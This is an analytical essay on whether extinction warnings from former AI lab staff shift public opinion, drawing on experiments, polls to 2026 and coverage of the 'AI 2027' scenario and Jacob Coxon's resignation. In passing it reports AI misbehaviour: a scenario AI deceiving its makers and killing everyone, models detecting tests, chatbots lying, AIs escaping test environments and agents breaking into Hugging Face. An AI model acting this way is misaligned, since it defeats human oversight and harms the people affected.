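### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

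Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test an argument critics had been making since 2023, that talk of extinction leaves less attention for biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. A *Nature* editorial that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In the first experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines were slightly more concerned about present harms than the control group, rating AI's capability of causing such harms 0.18 points higher on the 1 to 5 scale. If the argument were right about ordinary readers, the headlines should have made them less concerned.

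The second experiment gave the critics some support, but the result was probably due to chance. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, which just missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference well within chance. People in every group of that last experiment still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

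This is strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers care less about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and takes the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

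Her caution makes sense, because survey respondents can rate every danger 9 out of 10 without having to choose between them. The critics were mostly worried about institutions such as governments and funders, which have limited time and money. If a parliamentary committee spends a day on superintelligence, it has one less day for facial recognition, and a foundation that funds work on one danger has less money for the others.

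Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider that side of the argument. They break it into a claim that talk of extinction has four effects and a claim that these effects amount to distraction. The four effects are:

- more hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominating policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves;
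- companies steering public debate towards future risks;
- politicians concentrating on future AI in the laws they propose.

They think most of this is unsupported. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew, and organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding.

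One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and so has a stake in the answer. More importantly, their examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but they don't show what those politicians would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. Newsom might have signed more bills or the same ones. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. Researchers could test for them by giving grant-makers or legislators' staff different briefings and asking them to divide a fixed budget between present and future risks.

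### Experts and newcomers

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included a small experiment. He randomly gave each expert one of four readings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies; part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI; or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

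Readers' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One reader complained of naive extrapolation from a graph in one reading, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a short text cannot shift, but his experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. If he compared only their answers after reading, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Comparing how much each person changed would narrow that margin, but perhaps not enough. Hoes and Gilardi found an effect of about 0.25 points in the general public, and an effect that small could easily have gone undetected here.

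More people changed their views at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction by AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections. He asked, for example, whether systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in surveys both before and after.

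*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The median rose more because the survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for an exact number, and the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

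| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard many unfamiliar arguments might have rated their earlier knowledge as only "a little".

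Self-selection limits these results more than the small sample does. People who find extinction by AI absurd don't attend, so the survey cannot show how they would have reacted. Forty people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to the end. This audience started at 50%, so even its newcomers were not typical members of the public.

The study had no control group, and the same demand effect applies as in the Observatory's studies, perhaps more strongly because the speaker was in the room. Soares is also a co-author. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so the 70% is not their forecast of what will happen.

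Interviews with former lab employees also attract a self-selected audience, so the Harvard result may indicate fairly well how their viewers respond, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone saw one.

### Worry and action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction do not get people to act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for stronger rules on AI.

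They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. They also point to Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low apart from brief peaks, including one when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more after news reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

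Their main new evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose which would make them most likely and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth.

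This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose, but it cannot show whether a message works at all. A warning of extinction could make many people want to sign a petition and still come last if the other themes were more persuasive. Rethink Priorities' forced choice in 2023 had the same limitation. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. A single line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" greatly lowered the mental health average.

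Johanna's experiment gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim that fear of extinction doesn't move people to act. Readers of her frightening article were more likely than the control group to support a pause and to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. The last two effects were small, and people may not do what they say they will. Neither her experiment nor the one by Trippenbach and colleagues measured behaviour.

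Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation take existential risk seriously and hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they favour campaigning on jobs and children, and their test supports that strategy. A campaigner choosing one message for the general public has reason to follow their ranking. The ranking is less relevant to former lab staff, who mostly speak about extinction because they believe it is likely and would lose some credibility if they switched to whichever danger tested best.

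### Whether the effects last

None of these researchers surveyed their participants again weeks later, so Hoes and Gilardi's figures, like the Observatory's, describe opinions minutes after reading. Otto says that in earlier research about half of such an effect tended to persist. If that applied here, the Observatory's 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points, but nobody has checked.

In the Observatory's December 2022 survey, 6.9% of American participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they had seen any article or video. By April 2023, the share was 12.3%. It rose by only about five points even though ChatGPT became famous and the call for a six-month pause made headlines during those months. In the experiment itself, a single article or video led around 40% of participants to add AI to their list or move it up, though the comparison is rough.

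Many people had probably not come across a warning about extinction in those four months, and some who had would have forgotten it. A warning's immediate effect therefore probably overstates its effect on public opinion. Repetition could strengthen the effect if someone who hears a new insider's warning every month becomes steadily more worried, but that person may instead get used to the warnings, and single-session experiments can't show which happens.

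### The missing test of messengers

No published experiment appears to have kept an extinction warning the same and changed only the person giving it. Researchers have done this for AI's environmental impact, attributing the same kind of information to either a scientist or a journalist. In the available comparisons of extinction warnings, other things change along with the speaker. Experts in Field's study read either Russell, an academic, or Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose texts were quite different.

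Such a comparison can easily mislead, as the CNN report on Hawking in the Observatory's first study shows. One reader of Otto's summary thought the report had been especially effective and suggested Hawking's reputation as a reason. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that most of the video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that the CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had not been especially effective.

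The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could use the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, because very different people signed it. They could truthfully tell one group that a former Google researcher (Hinton) had signed it, another that the chief executive of an AI company (Altman) had, and a third that a university professor (Yoshua Bengio) had. Leaving out the names would stop fame from affecting the result. A fourth group would see no statement.

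To find out how many people they needed, the researchers could use a standard rule of thumb:

people per group ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many people, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose *s* is 1.2 on a five-point scale, about the same as for Field's experts, and changing the messenger has half the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, so *d* is 0.125. Each group would then need about 1,475 people, for a total of 5,900, a little over half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

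The researchers should ask participants for a probability and a level of worry, along with an open question about the country's most important problems. They should also offer participants a real petition to sign, and repeat the questions a month later. Another group could read that the former employee had resigned to speak freely. Comparing this group's answers with the first group's would help separate the effect of having worked at a lab from the effect of having resigned to speak freely.

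## 2025 to August 2026: former staff as regular commentators, and public opinion at the time

In January 2025, Steven Adler, who had recently left OpenAI after four years, posted on X that the global race to build AGI was a "very risky gamble". Nolan (2025) reported the post for *Fortune* in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. The word "another" in the headline suggests that stories about departing safety researchers were already familiar by then.

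Adler started a newsletter afterwards, and in May he spent two hours on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution discussing the development of GPT-3 and GPT-4, arguments inside OpenAI and its move away from being a nonprofit (*OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, 2025). In October he wrote an opinion article for *The New York Times*, and he also gave an interview to WIRED.

The article was about erotica and mental health, not extinction. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *Moral hazard*, in which Adler recalls leading OpenAI's product safety team in spring 2021. The team discovered that a customer's text-based role-playing game was turning into sexual fantasies, some involving children. The player started some of these fantasies and the AI started others. According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Adler also argued that OpenAI was doing too little for users whose mental health suffered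 while they used ChatGPT.

Adler connects this to the larger danger by arguing that companies hoping to build enormously powerful technology should first show that they can manage the risks they already face. Unlike a p(doom), this gives readers something they can check. But his argument is about whether to trust OpenAI, and it is little help in judging how likely a catastrophe is. He saw the 2021 problem himself, but by October 2025 he had been outside the company for months and was relying partly on his independent research.

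More staff resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the first half of 2026, so journalists had more former insiders to interview. Daniel Kokotajlo was the best known of those who had left earlier.

### "AI 2027" as a media event

In early April 2025, a year after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In the story, AI agents learn to do the work of software engineers by early 2027 and then speed up AI research. According to Inference Magazine's summary, *AI 2027*, human researchers no longer contribute anything by June, and by September research is 50 times faster than in 2025. The United States and China race each other, and most governments know little about it until a whistleblower tells *The New York Times*.

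The leading American company then finds signs that its AI is deceiving it, and the story has two possible endings. In one, the company chooses a quick fix that only hides the problem, and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control.

Kokotajlo's co-authors included Thomas Larsen, who had run a policy group, and Romeo Dean, a leader of a Harvard student group on AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped with the writing and publicity. But Kokotajlo gave most of the interviews. In the weeks after publication he appeared on five of the six shows listed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The shows ranged from *The New York Times*' technology podcast to that of the conservative host Glenn Beck. Almost a million people visited the website, and 166,000 watched an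 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team also gave a talk at OpenAI.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the story, but he may not have taken from it what Kokotajlo intended. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic complains that people broadly took it as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that the story was a forecast and that such events would be "quite bad for humanity".

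The authors replied to their critics at length and offered to bet against them. One sceptic, Diego Basch, bet $100 that AI would not reach the story's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Another, Steve Newman, questioned the speed of the story's final phase. The authors thought that getting from the first superhuman systems to full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help but only a year or so with it, which Newman put at a 250-fold speed-up. He pointed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that only partly gets faster:

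overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f / s )

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 99% of the work 250 times faster and the other 1% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 72 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the job go more than 100 times faster. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

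The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He said that if AIs outdo the best humans at every research task, no part of the research has to wait for slower human work. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold the AIs back, and thought critics should argue about that instead. Anyone can follow this disagreement with a little patience, but it would be hard to fit into a television interview.

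### What each format keeps and cuts

Kokotajlo spoke with Douthat for about an hour in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), six weeks after *AI 2027* was published. Within the first few minutes, he said "I might be wrong about all this stuff" and that he now expected the key events in 2028 instead of 2027.

Douthat objected that even a superintelligence would need five to ten years to fill the world with robot plumbers, because it would still need land and supply chains. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go much faster, because the United States had turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years during the Second World War.

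Listeners could also hear the limits of Kokotajlo's inside knowledge. When Douthat asked what the leaders of AI companies privately wanted, Kokotajlo replied that it was hard to tell. He said the companies had held internal discussions about losing control of AI for years. He also cited emails that had come out in court as evidence of their fears of an AI dictatorship, so that claim did not depend on his word.

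The titles and descriptions used to promote long podcasts leave out much of this. In July 2026 Kokotajlo spent two hours on The Diary Of A CEO, one of the most popular interview podcasts. The title of the episode, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (Bartlett, 2026), included a "70% chance of going horribly wrong", and its description turned this into a 70% chance of human extinction. Kokotajlo corrected the extinction reading the same month, but many more people see a title than listen for two hours.

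He had also come to talk about something more hopeful, a sequel his team had just published called "AI 2040: Plan A". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list rather than another prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) spent a whole episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on the plan, including how the United States and China might agree to slow down.

A newspaper reporter decides which parts of an interview to keep, but also checks them. When Kevin Roose interviewed Kokotajlo for *The New York Times* in 2024, he asked Microsoft about the claim concerning its Bing test and printed the company's denial. A podcast host who hears a new accusation during recording can rarely do that. But Roose's paraphrase of the 70% figure gave no time span, and readers had no transcript to check for one.

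In his opinion article, Adler could choose his own words and explain what his job had been, which matters when a writer's authority comes from having worked at a lab. But an opinion article usually makes one argument, and no interviewer asks how sure the writer is. It also needs a subject in the news, and Adler's in October 2025 was erotica and chatbots, which readers were already arguing about.

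Television leaves the least room for qualification. Kokotajlo's interview with Ronny Chieng of *The Daily Show* aired on 24 March 2026, in a 36-minute episode that also covered Iran, airport queues and immigration agents and included an interview with an actor, according to TheTVDB's *Sterling K. Brown* (2026). Kokotajlo gave his 70% estimate, used the word "extinction" and guessed that the danger was "something like five years" away, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. He also explained that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the goals its makers want, but viewers probably remembered the 70% figure more than anything else in the segment.

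Guests don't control how such a segment turns out. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Chieng had interviewed a few months earlier, described the process in the comments on *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI* (MartinBerlin, 2025). Chieng had "a bit of a script" and improvised a lot, while Wildeford had no script and had not seen Chieng's. They recorded many takes, which let Wildeford improve his answers but also let the producers choose among them. If Kokotajlo's segment worked the same way, his bluntest answer may have been one of several.

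All four formats favour guests with a warning. It is hard to build a programme around a former researcher who left for a better job and expects AI to turn out well. Even Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI without protest, made *Fortune*'s headline because of the probability he gave.

The opinions of technology workers are a useful check on the views of former lab staff, though few of these workers have been at a frontier lab. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 51% were not concerned and 43% were, close to the 41% of all respondents who were concerned.

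### The polls hardly moved

At the end of March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". After three years of open letters, resignations and podcasts, 45% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in April 2023. The 2026 figure was made up of 18% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned. Another 18% were not sure.

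YouGov puts the margin of error on the 2026 poll at 3.8 points. Its first poll in 2023 was so large that it adds almost no further error, so the true change probably lies between a fall of five points and a rise of three. Former staff could have persuaded a few people in every hundred without it showing in these figures, but they cannot have persuaded one in ten unless something else reassured nearly as many.

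This is less surprising given how few people they reached relative to the US population. Even if all of the million visitors to "AI 2027" had been American adults who became worried after reading it, the national figure would have risen by less than half a percentage point.

Other pollsters asked about AI in general. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by phone from 19 to 23 March 2026, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on an annual survey run with Bentley University. These three reports have no figures on extinction, but they show that attitudes toward AI were becoming more negative.

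| What respondents said | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | – | 45% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 44% | 55% |

Long-running surveys suggest that public opinion of AI soured around the time ChatGPT became famous and has since stayed roughly the same, apart from a dip and recovery in Gallup's figures. The data from 2025 and 2026 alone would give the impression that the public was turning sharply against AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was no higher three years later.

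Although the total held steady, opinion changed a lot within some age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

The share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs did rise between 2025 and 2026, from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls and from 73% to 79% in Gallup's. In YouGov's spring poll, 45% were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 63% about misleading deepfakes, compared with 18% about the end of the human race.

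Quinnipiac's results also differ from Monmouth's in 2015, when people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried about it than people who had heard nothing. In March 2026, 50% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The comparison is loose because Monmouth asked specifically about the threat to humanity, but unfamiliarity can no longer explain most of the general unease.

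Poll results still varied with question wording, as they had in 2023. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, yet the following spring only 45% were at least somewhat concerned about it. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 22% for asteroids.

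### Likely, but not a top issue

The American political magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

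Those three figures are enough to fill in a table of the whole sample:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, but either way, expecting AI to end humanity made surprisingly little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue. Most of the voters who listed AI did not think extinction likely, and may well have been thinking of jobs.

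The magazine's headline says that these voters "don't care", which is only one way to read the table.

Some of them may not have meant their first answer very seriously. "Likely" is easy to tick, and most people have never had to work out what they believe about the end of the world. The Yahoo/YouGov result fits this, since a person who had thought about it and really expected AI to destroy humanity would normally be at least somewhat concerned. The estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates fit too, since they fell sharply when the institute asked for odds and gave examples. Casual answering probably inflates the 27% a good deal, but it can't easily explain all of it, because even the few who would stand by their answer under questioning should raise the 7% well above the 5%.

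Voters could be putting other issues ahead of AI because they think extinction is decades away. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, far fewer people thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years than within 50, and a voter who expects it decades from now can reasonably vote on something else first. Kokotajlo's "five years" would remove that reason only for people who believe him.

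Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs gave a related explanation, that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

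People may also not make AI a voting issue because they feel that nothing can stop it. This would apply most to those who think extinction is likely. But 75% of respondents in YouGov's spring poll wanted more regulation of AI, and 74% in Quinnipiac's thought the government was not doing enough. They might still doubt that any politician will act, or that regulation would work. The polls don't show whether they do, because the pollsters did not ask people who expect extinction whether they think any law could prevent it.

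The simplest explanation is that voters who may name only two issues choose other problems first. YouGov's list of extinction causes, which allowed three picks, shows how strongly such a limit can affect results. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% to 12%), although in YouGov's later poll Democrats were more likely to worry about technology ending humanity (46% to 37%). Democrats had used many of their picks on climate change, which 56% of them chose, compared with 12% of Republicans.

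Climate change is also the best reason to think that the gap is not unique to AI. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, a third of Americans named it among the most likely causes of human extinction. But the AI Futures Project noted that only 1% had named it that spring when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. More than half chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction in the YouGov poll, and it hardly dominates elections either. If people treat long-established dangers the same way, we would have to reject explanations that depend on something special about AI, such as its resemblance to science fiction.

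The AI Futures Project predicted that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027, even if AI was already a formidable autonomous hacker. It based this on the climate figure and on its expectation that companies would keep their most frightening systems secret. The group forecast this low level of public awareness even though it expects the public to be in mortal danger by then.

Yank-Jacobs thought a crisis might close the gap. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. A year earlier, Douthat had similarly suggested to Kokotajlo that people are bad at regulating against problems they have not yet lived through. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that with this problem, "by the time it's already happened, it's too late". He thought it was useful for science that chatbots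 were already being caught lying, because this gave researchers a couple of years to look for a lasting fix. But he did not expect such small failures to push the government to regulate, since nobody was dying. Pew finished its survey on 28 June 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

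## September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation and its coverage

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Earlier resignation posts had drawn far fewer views; *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in two days.

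Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had worked on safety, Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it takes in vast amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* profile, reports that he studied mathematics at Cambridge, tried commodity trading and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for people new to AI. A former colleague there called him a "normal researcher". A friend who thought pretraining might be dangerous once tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of it.

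Coxon's case is some evidence that worry has spread beyond the safety teams, whose members were presumably worried before they joined. But he already knew about the subject from reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school.

Sources differ on when Coxon joined Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon told Axios he had been there for four months and had left two months before his equity would have vested, which means he joined in about May 2026. TechSpot and International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* both say July. May is more likely, because the figure comes from Coxon himself and fits Anthropic's rule that equity vests after six months, whereas a July start would have left him about four months short. Either way, he worked at Anthropic only briefly and spent most of his three years in the industry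 at OpenAI.

### What Coxon claimed

In the thread and the interviews that followed, Coxon mixed what he had witnessed with colleagues' beliefs, predictions and advice. An outsider has reason to trust some of these more than others.

Coxon reported little that he had seen himself. He told Booth (2026), in *TIME*'s *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His first-hand observations were about daily life at work. He told Axios that models recognize when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. He also said that Anthropic's staff discuss their models' most powerful abilities in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. He published no documents or test results.

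In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He did not say how many of them believe this or how likely they think it is. Later in the thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake, so he can't have meant everyone who builds AI.

Coxon told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be decisive for humanity. He told Booth that he had discussed leaving with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry was taking significant risks but had accepted the race as inevitable. He also said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, but he named none of them, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

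Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He was describing a loss of control, which is not the same as extinction, and he did not say how likely it was. He told Booth there was "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong", which is the closest he came in these interviews to giving a p(doom).

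The forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves faster than people can supervise them. Coxon's main evidence for it was AI's rapid progress in mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in in July. His three years in pretraining probably help him judge how fast models are improving, but this evidence is public and other people can examine it too.

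Coxon recommended that the leading labs at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement. He was fairly optimistic about agreements between American labs, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked lab researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to call for different conditions. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had failed to say what people are supposed to do. The complaint is fair for ordinary readers, since nearly all his advice was for labs, their employees and governments.

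### From a thread to the evening news

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview before he posted anything. According to the *Journal*'s profile, he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his statements, as did researchers at non-profits that have warned of catastrophe for years. He had help from experienced people, but that has no bearing on whether he is right.

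The Next Web published Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, at 3:33 a.m. Eastern time on 9 September. The article already included a reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) followed that morning. By the afternoon, local outlets were carrying the Associated Press's report, including Minnesota's public radio site, which published it as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

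*TIME* published its interview at 4:21 p.m., and Axios followed with its own at 7:14 p.m. The same day, PBS News Hour's seven-minute segment *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) featured Amrith Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter who had written the exclusive. Coxon had a Wikipedia article by then.

He also spoke to WIRED and to Anderson Cooper of CNN. By 11 September, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 had quoted the CNN interview at length. In Bhutan, The Bhutanese reprinted the full *TIME* interview.

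Axios reported that the post had over 115 million views on the evening of 9 September, and Forlini reported over 150 million the following afternoon. If these figures and paddo's 169 million measure the same thing, nearly nine-tenths of the views in the first five days came within the first two. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views without reading the post. The view counts therefore don't support Lichtenberg's phrase "over 100 million accounts".

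Coxon thought his warning spread because it followed a run of incidents in which AI systems had escaped from their test environments. Lichtenberg stresses public anger about data centres, which most Americans opposed by spring 2026. Both may have helped. But when more than 1,000 lab employees signed their open letter in July, the Hugging Face break-in was already news and data centres were already unpopular, yet politicians responded much less, perhaps because one person's resignation makes a better story than a petition.

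Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Such cascades can start more or less by accident and spread true warnings as easily as false ones. The number of views is therefore no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma, who had said something similar seven months earlier to a far smaller audience.

### The headlines and what he told interviewers

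On CNN, Coxon said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He said current models could hack into things and badly damage infrastructure, but were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in future. Because he worked at Anthropic for only a few months, the fact that he had not seen such compromises offers limited reassurance, but it would probably surprise a reader who knows only that he called the company irresponsible.

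Of eleven reports by smaller or foreign outlets, only eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* kept both qualifications. TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje* and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* kept the point about current models but not the one about Anthropic. Two Greek reports, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* and Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, repeated a milder version of the Anthropic point from the *Journal*, that Coxon found the company's safety efforts earnest. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, in India's Free Press Journal, kept the point about Anthropic but not the one about current models.

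The other five kept neither. They were Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* in Turkey, RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* in Poland, Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* in Croatia, Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* in India, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) in China.

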